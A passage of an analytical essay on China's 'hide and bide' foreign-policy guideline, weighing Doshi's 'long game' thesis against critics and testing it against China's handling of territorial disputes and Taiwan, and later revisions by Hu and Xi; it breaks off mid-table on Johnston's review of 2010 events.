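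Defenders of this reading can answer that weakness was never Deng's only reason for restraint. When he refused to lead the Third World, he also said that leading would bring no benefit and that China would never claim hegemony. Lye Liang Fook, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, cites Deng's vow never to seek hegemony alongside the 1992 remark about becoming a big political power. Deng apparently saw no conflict between wanting China to be powerful and wanting it to be modest.

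A strong state also has a selfish reason to be modest, because its neighbours may combine against it if it frightens them. Otto von Bismarck, who unified Germany in 1871, feared such a coalition and spent much of the next two decades assuring Europe that Germany wanted no more territory. His successors were less careful, and by 1907 France, Russia and Britain had aligned against Germany. Chinese leaders have reasoned similarly. Zhu quotes a July 1991 speech in which Jiang Zemin said that the policy was not a sign of weakness but a way to avoid striking out in all directions and making enemies everywhere. Dai argues that a more developed China will need a peaceful environment even more, since it will have more trade and more partners to lose.

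This is a good reply, and it shows that modesty need not end when weakness does. But it makes modesty a calculation rather than a virtue. A state that is modest in order to prevent a coalition has less reason to be modest if the coalition forms anyway, or if the state becomes strong enough to face one. Bismarck's restraint also came after three successful wars, when Germany had what he wanted, whereas China in 2010 still had unsettled claims to Taiwan, the South China Sea and parts of the Himalayas.

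### What a better translation can settle

In *Translation Matters*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examines a similar dispute over a speech by Xi Jinping. In 2020, the US State Department quoted Xi as wanting a future in which China would "have the dominant position", and some commentators took this as proof that China sought to rule the world. Johnston translates the Chinese as a list: win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future. He found Chinese writers using the same list about student education, the training of officials and the development of Hunan province. He argues that the accurate translation supports no particular conclusion about China's long-term goals, including the conclusion that they are harmless.

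The argument over how to translate *taoguang yanghui* has much the same limits. A careful translator can show that "hide" is a fair translation, that "bide our time" is not in the four characters but is how many Chinese readers understand them, and that the idea of revenge comes from a different idiom. But the translation can't show what Chinese leaders planned to do with their power. In 1995, they could have told their diplomats to keep a low profile whether they meant to dominate Asia by 2050 or to stay modest forever.

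## The case that it was a strategy of waiting for power

Rush Doshi, an American scholar of Chinese foreign policy, tries to work out those plans by comparing what Party leaders told their own officials with what China then bought, joined and signed. Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, argues that *taoguang yanghui* was conditional from the start, and that China would keep quiet while the United States looked strong and threatening and do more once the United States looked weaker. He wrote the book at Brookings, a Washington think tank, and was working on China policy in President Biden's National Security Council when it came out.

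### Blunting, building and expanding

According to Doshi, a dominant state, or hegemon, controls other states by forcing them, rewarding them, and convincing them that its leadership is rightful. A rising state that wants to take its place without a war starts by weakening the hegemon's hold over it, which Doshi calls "blunting". It can then try to gain the same kinds of control over its neighbours, which he calls "building". If it tries to build too early, it will fail, because the hegemon can still stop it. Once it has done both in its own region, it can try them worldwide, which he calls "expansion".

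A state moves from one stage to the next when its leaders change their minds about how much stronger the hegemon is and how threatening it is. In the 1980s China's leaders saw the United States as much stronger but not very threatening, since both countries were working against the Soviet Union. The crisis of 1989 to 1991 made the United States seem more threatening.

| Strategy | Years | Events that changed China's view of the United States | Examples of conduct |
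|---|---|---|---|
| Blunting | 1989–2008 | Tiananmen, the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse | Mines, missiles and submarines; joining and slowing regional bodies; seeking permanent trade status |
| Building | 2008–2016 | The global financial crisis | Aircraft carriers; a Chinese-led development bank; the Belt and Road infrastructure programme |
| Expansion | From about 2017 | Brexit, Donald Trump's election, the pandemic | Seeking leadership in global institutions, advanced technology and overseas bases |

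*Taoguang yanghui* was the slogan of the blunting years. Doshi links the shift from blunting to building with Hu Jintao's 2009 change to the guidance. He also distances himself from Michael Pillsbury, a Pentagon official who claims China has had a secret plan for supremacy since 1949. In Doshi's account, China's leaders have a lasting ambition to restore the country's greatness, but they change their strategy when events surprise them.

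### How Doshi looks for a strategy

Doshi says a state has a grand strategy only if it deliberately coordinates its military, economic and political tools towards the same ends, a standard he thinks most great powers don't meet. To show that China does, he looks for the strategy's main ideas in authoritative texts, for institutions able to carry it out, and for conduct that matches it.

He takes the problem from Eyre Crowe, a British diplomat who in 1907 tried to work out whether Germany's quarrelsome foreign policy followed a design or was a muddle. Crowe cautiously concluded that it probably followed a design. People still disagree about whether he was right, even though historians have long had access to the German archives.

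Doshi built a database of leaders' speeches, memoirs and daily records from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese shopping sites. The Party ranks its statements, from highest to lowest, as "line", "guideline" and "policy", so a researcher can follow how an authoritative phrase changes over time. Doshi treats *taoguang yanghui* as a strategic guideline, which would put it above ordinary diplomatic and military guidance. Yamazaki's finding that the phrase appears in no Party congress document gives some reason to doubt that ranking.

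Doshi's argument relies on the Communist Party, whose centralised structure lets it direct generals, trade negotiators and diplomats together. But the Foreign Ministry and the army spent much of the 1990s arguing over policy, so the Party probably coordinated them less well than his argument requires.

In Brookings' *The Long Game* (2021), a discussion from the launch of Doshi's book, the defence analyst Jackie Deal explained that Doshi gives more weight to a speech to insiders than to one written for foreigners. By this rule, Jiang Zemin's August 1998 speech to China's envoys is one of the best texts on the subject. The text came out eight years later, according to The Japan Times' *Jiang pushed history in Japan ties* (2006).

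### What Jiang told the envoys

In *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin, Volume II*, Jiang (2012) begins by arguing that the United States was the only superpower, wanted to stay that way, and would keep its lead for a considerable time. But other powers were gaining ground, he said, and this trend towards "multipolarity" would help to restrain American dominance. He warned that some people in every Western country did not want a socialist China to grow strong. Whether Western governments chose containment or engagement, he said, their underlying aim was to change China's political system.

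He then told the diplomats to continue "for a long time" to observe calmly, respond coolly and never claim leadership. He said China should "hide our capacities and bide our time, preserve ourselves, and develop gradually". His reasons were "China's national conditions and the international balance of power".

The Party's own translation bureau produced this English wording. Two years before it appeared, Xiong Guangkai had attacked almost the same words in Pentagon reports as a mistranslation. The bureau's choice makes it very hard to blame the phrase on American hostility, though it doesn't prove what Jiang meant in Chinese.

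The two reasons matter more than the translation. Doshi reads "multipolarity" and the "international balance of forces" as polite names for the gap between Chinese and American power. If so, Jiang was telling his diplomats to keep a low profile because of that gap, and the advice would lose much of its basis if the gap closed. Jiang said that circumstances dictated the low profile, not that it was a virtue or a Chinese tradition, and he said so in private, where he had no foreigners to reassure or alarm. This passage is probably the best evidence against the lasting-modesty reading.

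Jiang's remarks give less support to Doshi's larger story. Jiang named no date or level of strength at which the low profile should end. He promised only that China would take on "greater international responsibility" as its standing improved, and said developing countries hoped it would. He did not talk about pushing the United States out of Asia. One of his two reasons, "national conditions," was about China itself, since the phrase is a stock Party expression for the country's size, poverty and stage of development. A richer China could have outgrown that reason without any change in the United States.

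Other parts of the speech fit neither modesty nor careful waiting. The Japan Times reported that Jiang told the diplomats to keep raising wartime history with Japan "forever". Modest states don't usually plan to lecture a neighbour indefinitely. A state trying to avoid a hostile coalition should also have avoided this, because Japan was then tightening its alliance with the United States.

Jiang also said that socialism would inevitably replace capitalism worldwide, although the process would be long and complicated. In *Time running out in China's waiting game*, a review of Doshi's book in Engelsberg Ideas, the Cambridge historian Brendan Simms describes China's earlier posture as a Marxist kind of waiting, confident that history was going its way. This would also be deferral, but looser than the kind Doshi describes, because a leader who thinks the result is inevitable can wait for it without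 having decided what to do when it comes.

### Mines, missiles and submarines

The military evidence begins with China's reaction to the Gulf War. Before the war, Chinese naval thinking was moving towards "sea control", the ability to hold and use distant waters. Afterwards, according to Doshi, China turned to "sea denial", which only requires making the waters near China too dangerous for the American navy. Denial is far cheaper, because a mine or missile costs very little compared with the ship it can sink. China went on to build the world's largest stock of naval mines, its largest submarine fleet and the first ballistic missile designed to hit ships. It put off acquiring aircraft carriers, which would have been easy targets for the Americans and frightened China's neighbours.

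The weapons alone are weak evidence of a waiting strategy, because a state with modest aims might also choose cheap coastal defences. But Chinese planners vowed to build "whatever the enemy fears", and the enemy they had in mind was the United States. They also postponed carriers without renouncing them. After 2008, when China was richer and, Doshi thinks, its leaders had become less afraid of the American reaction, it put money into carriers, marines and overseas bases, as one would expect from a state that had been waiting.

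We would expect the same from a state that had been poor. In the early 1990s, China would have struggled to pay for a carrier force or to build the aircraft for one. The army also had to plan for a war over Taiwan, in which its biggest problem would be American ships coming to help the island. It would have wanted mines, missiles and submarines for that war even if China had no ambitions beyond Taiwan.

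Doshi partly answers the argument about Taiwan. He finds that China made the main decisions and early investments in these weapons after the Gulf War, several years before the 1995–96 crisis that many people think pushed China towards them. The crisis therefore can't be the origin of the policy, but Taiwan could still be a reason for it, since Chinese generals had been thinking about the island since 1949.

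His argument is stronger against the idea that the navy simply bought what it wanted. Admiral Liu Huaqing, who commanded the navy for most of the 1980s, had campaigned for aircraft carriers, but someone above the navy kept refusing, for reasons that may have been strategic or merely financial.

The Stanford political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro (2022), in *China's Grand Strategy*, thinks Doshi was too selective in choosing his three weapons. She points out that the number of Chinese destroyers rose between 2000 and 2010 while the number of submarines fell. China was also building up its shipyards, its air defences and its ability to attack satellites, one of which it destroyed in a 2007 test. It kept its nuclear force small, although nuclear weapons are in some ways the best means of keeping an enemy away.

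Mastro does not think this refutes the argument, and many of those destroyers carried weapons for attacking other ships, which is consistent with denial. The dates are a bigger problem, because if large warships are a sign of building, China was doing some building well before the financial crisis. The half-finished Soviet hull that became its first aircraft carrier reached Dalian in 2002. Doshi's more careful wording, that the crisis "accelerated" a shift in military strategy, fits these facts better than a clean break in 2008.

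### Regional bodies and the American market

China had been wary of regional organisations, but in the 1990s it joined the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and the ASEAN Regional Forum. Doshi thinks it joined because Chinese officials feared that Washington would use these bodies to spread liberal rules, or even turn one into an Asian version of NATO. As a member, China could slow the organisations down, use their procedures to limit what the Americans did, and reassure neighbours who might otherwise have joined a coalition against it.

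A modest state would also join regional organizations, so the argument depends on how China behaved as a member. A state that only wanted good relations would have had little reason to stop these organizations from becoming effective. But several Southeast Asian governments also preferred them weak. They disliked binding rules and outside interference, and they were not trying to displace anyone. In Yamazaki's account, China's Foreign Ministry also wanted regional diplomacy partly to strengthen its position against the army. Doshi's account better explains why China stalled, while Yamazaki's explains why its enthusiasm grew in 1996.

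Trade is the hardest of the three cases to judge. After Tiananmen, members of Congress regularly threatened to revoke China's most-favoured-nation status, which gave its exports normal American tariff rates and had to be renewed every year. Losing it could have seriously damaged the Chinese economy. China therefore pushed for permanent normal trade relations, which Congress approved in 2000, and joined the World Trade Organization the next year.

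In Doshi's view, China wanted to end Washington's ability to threaten to close the American market whenever it liked. China did not try to trade less with the United States, and even became more dependent on its market. This fits quiet preparation very well, because China grew both richer and harder to coerce while alarming hardly anyone.

China may instead have wanted the deal for commercial reasons, since any government with a large export industry would want to be rid of a yearly vote on its tariffs. Doshi replies that a purely commercial motive would not explain why China accepted the political risk. He told the Brookings audience that Jiang gathered ministers and provincial leaders to warn them that Western forces hoped to use China's membership of the World Trade Organization to overthrow its system of government. The warning shows that Jiang went ahead despite seeing a danger, but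 he may have done so because the economic gains were enormous.

### Reviewers' doubts

Even the sceptical reviewers accept much of this. Mastro calls the analysis of the years from 1989 to 2016 well argued. Ethan Paul, an analyst at a Washington institute that favours military restraint, also accepts that China spent decades blunting American power. But in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, Paul (2021) sees an insecure government protecting itself from a much stronger one, and finds the evidence that China wants to replace the United States worldwide comparatively weak.

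Doshi's own recommendations help Paul's case. He wants the United States to protect its existing position by copying blunting, which would mean buying cheap denial weapons and joining Chinese-led institutions to slow them down. If a state can blunt a rival to keep what it has, then blunting alone can't show that China was preparing to take over. The texts have a similar problem, because Doshi has many documents in which Chinese leaders say they fear the United States, but far fewer from before 2008 in which they say what they would do with more power.

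Mastro's main objection is that Doshi does not show that Deng, Jiang and Hu had already chosen what would come next, although all three indicated that China's strategy would change with the balance of power. She thinks China wanted power so that it could decide later how to use it. She compares this to the reform-era maxim about crossing a river by feeling for the stones, which means proceeding carefully, one step at a time, without a fixed plan. On her account, China would still have been postponing choices until it was stronger, but without a plan to displace the United States.

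She also notes that China was founding institutions before 2008, including a forum with African states in 2000 and, in 2001, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group with Russia and Central Asian countries. Doshi answers that China never gave these bodies the formal structure of its later development bank. That is true, but it means the change in 2008 was one of degree.

Other scholars date the turning points differently or doubt that they were so sharp. Goldstein (2020), in *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping*, also finds three approaches since 1992, but he dates the shift to a more active one to 1996, when nobody in Beijing thought American power was fading. *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* concludes that much of China's diplomacy in 2010 stayed within the range set under Jiang and Hu.

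David Edelstein, a Georgetown political scientist, asked at the Brookings event why the strategy did not change when American forces got bogged down in Iraq, and why Doshi explains so much by American power when China's own power was growing the whole time. He also thought Doshi's account lacked a discussion of Chinese domestic politics. Doshi had said earlier at the event that grand strategies turn slowly, like a large cargo ship. The Taiwan Strait crisis, the Kosovo war and the American response to the attacks of September 2001 confirmed that the United States was strong. The financial crisis was the first great shock to suggest otherwise, and Iraq added to it.

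This is plausible, but easy to say in hindsight. Doshi identifies the decisive shocks partly by the changes in strategy that followed them, and Edelstein's point about China's own growth still applies. By 2008 the Chinese economy was several times larger than in 1990, which would have tempted its leaders to do more even without the financial crisis.

Junyang Hu, then a graduate student in Chicago, makes a related criticism in *Why There Might Be No Long Game for China* (Oxford Political Review, 2021). Hu thinks Doshi sees China overtaking the United States and wrongly infers that China had long planned it. Deng told the United Nations secretary-general that China would not lead the developing countries because its first priority was its own economy, and Hu believes him. But even if Deng was sincere, his statement fits both views, because a state needs economic growth above all whether it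 is biding its time or only wants to be less poor.

Jude Blanchette, who studies Chinese politics at another Washington think tank, praised Doshi's research at Brookings but sometimes wondered why he had relied on one text and not another. Someone who selected the leadership's many warm statements about cooperation could describe a different China. Deal replied that Doshi explains his choices in an appendix and tests rival explanations of China's conduct in each chapter. The appendix helps a lot with ranking the available documents, but it can't make up for those the Party has never released.

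### What would prove him wrong

The claim that the guidance was conditional would be much weaker if someone found internal speeches from the 1990s telling officials to keep a low profile even after China caught up with the United States. Deng's remark that the Chinese should become more modest as they developed comes close, but he was talking about not boasting, and a powerful, ambitious state can also avoid boasting. Procurement records could weaken the military argument if they showed that the leadership turned down carriers only because it could not afford them. The delay would then be very little evidence of a strategy.

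Doshi's larger claim, that perceptions of American power drive the changes, needs evidence of those perceptions beyond the speeches announcing the changes. A leader who wanted a bolder policy for other reasons, such as pleasing nationalists at home, would also have good reason to tell officials that the balance of power had shifted. Intelligence assessments written before the decisions would be much better evidence, but the Party keeps them secret.

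Doshi's argument also implies that China's leaders would return to a quieter strategy if they came to believe that the United States was recovering and pulling away again. If they believed this but carried on as before, he would be wrong about what drives them.

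## Which disputes China postponed and which it did not

If China's leaders were waiting until they had more power, they should have postponed the disputes they expected to win later and avoided crises in the meantime. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counts twenty-three territorial disputes between China and its neighbours since 1949. China postponed some of them and settled most of the others, often accepting less than half the disputed land. But in the mid-1990s it also fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, which is hard to reconcile with keeping any kind of low profile.

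### Leaving the Senkakus to a wiser generation

China's best-known postponement, of the dispute over the Senkaku islands, predates the slogan. Deng went to Tokyo in October 1978 to bring a treaty of peace and friendship into force. On the 25th he spent 85 minutes with the prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, talking mostly about Korea, Taiwan and economic cooperation. The Japanese minutes, in the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting between Prime Minister Fukuda and Vice Premier Deng* (1978), record that he raised the islands only at the end, as though he had suddenly remembered them. He said they were not a subject for such a meeting, and that the next generation would probably be wiser and able to solve the problem. Fukuda thanked him for a frank exchange of views and moved on to the spirit of the treaty.

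At a press conference afterwards, Deng said that the two countries had agreed to leave the islands out of their talks when they established relations in 1972 and again when they negotiated the treaty. Japan denies that it agreed to shelve anything. When its foreign minister made that case in 2012, China Daily (2012) published a reply accusing him of citing only part of a conversation. The 1978 minutes contain Deng's offer but no Japanese acceptance, though silence suited Japan because it held the islands.

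Deng postponed the question of who owned the islands without conceding anything on it. In May 1979 he suggested to a visiting Japanese politician that the two countries could jointly develop the resources around the islands without addressing sovereignty, and China formally proposed this a month later.

China also acted to maintain its claim. Fravel (2016), in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, describes its approach before 2010 as low-key but notes one display of force, during the treaty negotiations. In March 1978, members of Japan's ruling party who opposed the treaty pressed their government to demand that China first recognise the islands as Japanese. The following month, dozens of Chinese fishing boats, some armed, gathered around the islands.

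Deng was plainly deferring a settlement, but it is less clear that he was counting on future strength, since he spoke of more wisdom rather than more power. He also told Fukuda that China would probably still be poor after its modernisation programme and would still need Japan's help, which gave him a good reason not to quarrel over uninhabited rocks. Trying to take them would also have been dangerous because, as Fravel points out, the United States is bound by treaty to help defend territory that Japan administers.

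However, time usually helps whoever holds the disputed territory, and Japan held all of the islands. A Chinese leader who expected the balance of power to stay the same would have had to accept that China's claim was slowly getting weaker. The case therefore fits the view that China was waiting until it was stronger, but it also fits a government that wanted Japanese money more than it wanted the islands.

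### Joint development in the South China Sea

Deng made similar offers about the Spratlys, reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several governments claim. In June 1986 he told Philippine Vice President Salvador Laurel that the issue should not get in the way of friendship. In April 1988 he proposed to President Corazon Aquino that they set the dispute aside and pursue joint development, and he also told her that the islands had always been Chinese.

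The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Set aside dispute and pursue joint development* divides the formula into four parts, the first of which is that the disputed territory belongs to China. When conditions are "not ripe" for a full solution, the two sides may postpone discussing sovereignty, but China does not give it up. Meanwhile they can develop the area together, which should help prepare for an eventual settlement of who owns it. A foreign government that accepted all four parts would therefore concede sovereignty to China before joint development began.

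China proposed setting the Spratly dispute aside, but it still occupied reefs there. In March 1988, a month before Deng's offer to Aquino, Chinese and Vietnamese forces fought in the islands. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) reports that China occupied six features in the Spratlys that year. It had held none before, and a claimant with no foothold has much to lose from delay if its rivals keep building.

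*China's Strategy in the South China Sea* (Fravel, 2011) describes a similar policy since the mid-1990s, with China delaying a settlement while consolidating its claims and deterring other states from strengthening theirs. The declaration China signed with the Southeast Asian states in 2002 dealt with building confidence and did not address sovereignty.

The Spratlys are better evidence than the Senkakus that China was waiting to grow stronger, since it used the delay to improve its position there, but they are poor evidence of lasting modesty. Expected growth may not have been the main reason for the delay, however. Fravel (2005) observes in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* that states lose very little by disputing remote islands, which may turn out to have oil or military uses, so any claimant has reason to leave the question open. The other Spratly claimants were doing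 much the same.

### The borders China settled

China was more willing to compromise on land than over islands. Fravel finds that it offered substantial compromises in seventeen of its twenty-three disputes. These were all sixteen on its land frontiers and one of the four over offshore islands, in which Mao gave a small island in the Gulf of Tonkin to North Vietnam in 1957. China offered no compromise over the Paracels, the Spratlys or the Senkakus, or over Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, which it regarded as part of the Chinese homeland.

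Many of the land settlements came just when China was supposed to be hiding and biding.

| Border | Main agreements | Disputed area (sq km) | What China received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | 1991 | 18 | reportedly half |
| Soviet Union, eastern sector | 1991 | about 1,000 | 52 percent of the river islands |
| Kazakhstan | 1994–98 | 2,420 | about 22 percent |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1996–99 | 3,656 | about 32 percent |
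| Vietnam | 1999 | 227 | half |
| Tajikistan | 1999–2002 | 28,430 | about 4 percent of the Pamir mountains, and half of the other sectors |

Tajikistan is the hardest of these cases to explain as a strategy of waiting. China dropped most of a claim it had pressed since the late nineteenth century, even though Tajikistan was a tiny new state coming out of a civil war and China's advantage over it was bound to grow. A government that was postponing settlements until it could dictate them would surely have postponed this one.

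The percentages slightly overstate China's generosity, because they depend on how much it originally claimed, and giving up a claim to mountains one does not control is easier than handing over a town. But the treaties did settle much larger grievances. Deng told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in May 1989 that Russia had taken more than 1.5 million square kilometres from China through unequal treaties. The University of Maryland's digital archive holds a record of the talk. China nevertheless accepted the general line of those borders. Some of the new agreements run to hundreds of pages, which would make it awkward to reopen the question.

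Fravel's explanation is that China's leaders were worried about their hold on power at home. An open border dispute sours relations with a neighbour, which matters much more when a government needs that neighbour's help. After Tiananmen, China wanted trade, diplomatic partners and the survival of neighbouring socialist governments. It dropped its insistence on settling the eastern and western sectors of the Soviet border together. When separatist violence broke out in Xinjiang, in China's far west, in the 1990s, China needed the new Central Asian states to deny the separatists shelter. Kyrgyzstan's president promised to do so when a border agreement was signed, and Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China and closed newspapers.

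One could try to rescue the waiting reading by arguing that China was securing its land borders so it could concentrate on the United States. This may well have been one effect of the settlements, but it does not explain their timing very well. China and the Soviet Union concluded their draft agreement in 1990, before the full extent of Soviet weakness was known. China also signed many of the Central Asian agreements before the Americans took much interest in the region. Fravel adds that Chinese defence spending and training did not keep pace with the change in the balance of power after 1991, as one would expect if fear of Washington were driving policy. (Doshi's evidence about mines and missiles points the other way, although a country can change what it buys without spending much more.)

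The settlements fit the modest reading better, since China gave up land to weaker neighbours and did not ask for it back as it grew. But China got help with repression in return, so modesty was hardly its motive. The army reportedly withdrew its members from the working group on the Vietnamese border in protest at the concessions, which lends some support to the idea of a struggle with hardliners at home.

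The largest land dispute, with India over about 125,000 square kilometres, stayed open. Agreements in 1993 and 1996 reduced tension along the border but did not settle the dispute. China reportedly offered a compromise again in 1996, so the delay was not purely its own choice.

### The 1992 law and Mischief Reef

On 25 February 1992, four days after Deng's southern tour ended, China's legislature adopted the *Law on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone*. Article 2 lists Taiwan, the Senkakus, the Paracels and the Spratlys as Chinese land. Article 6 requires foreign warships to get permission before they enter China's territorial sea, and a later article allows Chinese authorities to order them out. Japan protested at the inclusion of the Senkakus. The United States does not accept that warships need permission for innocent passage, meaning a direct and peaceful transit.

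The law was technically consistent with Deng's formula, whose first part was Chinese sovereignty. But it put the islands in a statute after Deng had told Fukuda that they need not come up. Given the quarrel between the army and the Foreign Ministry that Yamazaki describes, the law is one of the better cases for the domestic reading, because it shows a hard line winning in Beijing nearly four years before the ministry began to promote the slogan.

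China was more careful about drawing baselines, the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea. The *Declaration of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), also on the United Nations' website, sets them out for only part of the mainland coast and for the Paracels, which China had fully controlled since it took the last of them from South Vietnam in 1974. China drew none around the Senkakus or the Spratlys, where doing so would have made the dispute more immediate.

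In February 1995 the Philippines announced that it had found Chinese structures on Mischief Reef, in the Spratlys, about 240 kilometres from the Philippine island of Palawan. Fravel dates the occupation to 1994. China said the structures were shelters for fishermen. The reef had been uninhabited and no one died, but Deng had twice told Philippine leaders that the dispute should not harm their friendship.

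American forces had left their last Philippine base in November 1992, and Washington's response to the occupation was mild. In May 1995 the State Department said that it opposed the use or threat of force in the Spratlys and would be seriously concerned by any limits on navigation, but it took no side on who owned the islands.

By seizing Mischief Reef, China frightened Southeast Asian governments it was trying to reassure, and gained only a reef that is mostly under water at high tide. The seizure makes more sense as part of the race for footholds, since another claimant might have occupied the reef if China had not. But China did not simply grow bolder over time, as it was readier to use its navy when it was weak than when it was much stronger. Ketian Zhang (2019) finds that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s, stopped using coercion there from 2000 to 2006,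 and resumed it after 2007, mostly by non-military means.

### Missiles near Taiwan

China broke most seriously with its low profile over Taiwan. In April 1995 the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, assured Qian Qichen that a visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, would not fit Washington's unofficial relationship with the island. A month later President Bill Clinton let Lee come. In June Lee spoke at Cornell University, where he had studied, and repeatedly referred to "the Republic of China on Taiwan".

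China began firing missiles into the sea north of Taiwan on 21 July, and held further tests and exercises that summer and autumn. In December the United States sent the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* through the Taiwan Strait. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired missiles into waters near the island's two main ports, which Fravel says effectively blockaded them. The United States then ordered two carrier groups, led by the *Independence* and the *Nimitz*, to the area. Lee won the election on 23 March with 54 percent of the vote, and in April the United States and Japan reaffirmed their alliance.

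This was a bad result for a country trying not to provoke a coalition. But Fravel offers a reason a patient government might still have done it. He finds that China has used force in only six of its twenty-three disputes, and usually when its position in that dispute was getting worse. He borrows the idea from theories of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be worse off later. Beijing had reason to think that if it did nothing, it would lose the chance to unify with Taiwan. Support for independence in Taiwan had risen from 8 percent in 1989 to 27 percent in 1994, and in 1992 the United States had agreed to sell the island 150 F-16 fighters, its largest arms sale there since 1979.

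This explanation could be made to fit any case, because one can call any quiet period waiting and any crisis a response to decline. Two later episodes help to test it. In July 1999 Lee described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations, and in August 2002 his successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of one country on each side of the strait. Both times, Washington quickly said that it still supported its one-China policy, and in 1999 Clinton told Jiang so himself by telephone. China protested loudly but did not use force. Two cases are not many, and the carriers may also have made Beijing more careful, but China's restraint is what one would expect if the crisis of 1995 was about American support for a separate Taiwan.

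China's leaders were preparing to invade Taiwan in 1950, until the Korean War broke out and the American navy moved into the strait. But in 1959 Deng told the Soviet ambassador that China would have to "wait a bit" for unification. In the 1978 meeting with Fukuda, he said that a gradual solution would be fine when the time was ripe, but he refused to promise not to use force, saying Taiwan was China's internal affair. Such patience worked well with Hong Kong. China left the colony under British rule for decades, until the lease on most of its land was running out. Britain began the talks in 1982 by asking to keep sovereignty after 1997, and within about eighteen months it was bargaining over the details of the handover.

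So China postponed disputes selectively. It was willing to leave sovereignty over the Senkakus and the Spratlys unsettled for a generation, as long as nobody settled it against China. It would postpone unification with Taiwan but not the question of sovereignty over the island, and it was willing to risk a crisis with the United States to make that clear. The modest reading fits this only if Taiwan is treated as a domestic matter, as Dai treated it. The waiting reading fits better, provided that a waiting state need not always keep quiet.

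## How the guidance was loosened and dropped

No Chinese leader announced the end of *taoguang yanghui*. In speeches to officials, Hu Jintao qualified it in 2009 and Xi Jinping replaced it in 2013, but neither said he was correcting Deng. China's conduct changed on a different schedule, hardening first in the seas off its coast, while Hu was still in charge and officials were still using the phrase, and only years later in trade and everyday diplomacy.

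### From "actively" to "dare to fight"

At a conference in July 2009, Hu told diplomats to uphold (*jianchi*) *taoguang yanghui* and to "actively" (*jiji*) get something accomplished. Chinese scholars told China Brief that Hu himself settled the argument over the wording. The old warnings against taking the lead or "raising banners" were apparently repeated at the conference, though a newspaper editorial reprinted on the *People's Daily* website claimed Hu had discarded the low profile. The activity he had in mind was mostly unthreatening. He wanted China to help deal with the global financial crisis, and Premier Wen Jiabao added climate change.

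Doshi thinks the crisis had changed the leaders' view of American power. The evidence from the conference is mixed. Hu said that the prospect of a multipolar world had become clearer, whereas in 2006 he had called the path to it "tortuous". However, the leadership had turned down the Foreign Ministry's proposal for a larger conference. According to several of China Brief's sources, it did so because the international situation had not changed dramatically since 2006. It would be strange for leaders who believed the crisis had transformed the balance of power to conclude this less than a year after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

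Xi took over the Party in November 2012 and at first mostly repeated Hu's cautious phrases. In October 2013 he told a conference on neighbouring states that China should pursue diplomacy with them in a spirit of *fenfa youwei*, or striving for achievement. Kawashima points out in *The Xi Jinping Administration's View of the International Order* that Xi dropped the half of the old slogan about keeping a low profile and strengthened the other half, *yousuo zuowei*, or accomplishing something. The new phrase removes the limit implied by "something".

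The official English text is much milder than the speech's reputation. In *Diplomacy with Neighboring Countries Characterized by Friendship, Sincerity, Reciprocity and Inclusiveness*, Xi (2021) asks officials to "work harder" (*fenfa youwei* in the Chinese) at relations with the neighbours and to let them share in China's growth. The passage does not call for confrontation, and a reader of the English would hardly guess that Xi had changed a guideline.

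The third change came on 6 March 2023, when Xi offered a 24-character list of his own. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Moritz Rudolf of Yale had compared it with Deng's list and predicted that it would become the new foreign policy mantra. Roctus and Dessein (2023), two Belgian China scholars, thought Xi's list elevated or superseded Deng's formula.

| Date | Speaker | Low profile | Call to act |
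|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2009 | Jiang, Hu | *taoguang yanghui* | *yousuo zuowei*, "get something accomplished" |
| July 2009 | Hu | "uphold" *taoguang yanghui* | "actively" get something accomplished |
| October 2013 | Xi | absent | *fenfa youwei*, "strive for achievement" |
| March 2023 | Xi | absent | *jiji zuowei*, "be proactive and achieve things"; *ganyu douzheng*, "dare to fight" |

Xi kept more of Deng's guidance than this comparison suggests. In the Chinese text of his remarks, which China Daily carried, he explains the list by telling his audience to observe the world calmly, respond with composure and hold their ground. These are Deng's first three maxims almost word for word. Xi's "be proactive" also echoes Hu's "actively". He left out Deng's advice to hide one's strength, seem unclever and never take the lead.

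Xi was speaking to political advisers from private business, and he spent most of the talk assuring them that the Party regarded entrepreneurs as its own people. He explained "dare to fight" as the whole population pulling together through one hard battle after another. In the same talk, though, he accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". This broke more clearly with the low profile than the 24 characters did, because Chinese leaders had usually avoided naming the United States in such complaints.

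### Johnston's doubts about 2010

By 2010 many American journalists and scholars were describing a newly "assertive" China. Johnston complains in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* that they rarely defined the term. He defines assertive diplomacy as explicitly threatening another state with clearly harsher consequences than before. He then examines the seven events commentators cited most.

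| Event | What critics saw | What Johnston found |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen climate summit, December 2009 | Rude obstruction | China had refused binding limits since the early 1990s |
| American arms sales to Taiwan, January 2010 | A fierce new reaction | Familiar language, plus a new threat to punish arms companies that China apparently never carried out |
| The Dalai Lama's visit to President Obama, February 2010 | A tougher protest | A slightly milder protest than in 2007 |
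| South China Sea, from March 2010 | A claim that the sea was a "core interest" | The story was probably false, but China's conduct there did harden |
| Planned American carrier exercise in the Yellow Sea, July 2010 | Hostility to American forces | A Chinese general spoke first and the Foreign Ministry followed him |
| Japan's arrest of a Chinese trawler captain, September 2010 | Unprecedented pressure | A controlled escalation, and probably a predictable one |
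| North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island, November 2010 | Protection of an aggressor | The usual call for calm on all sides |

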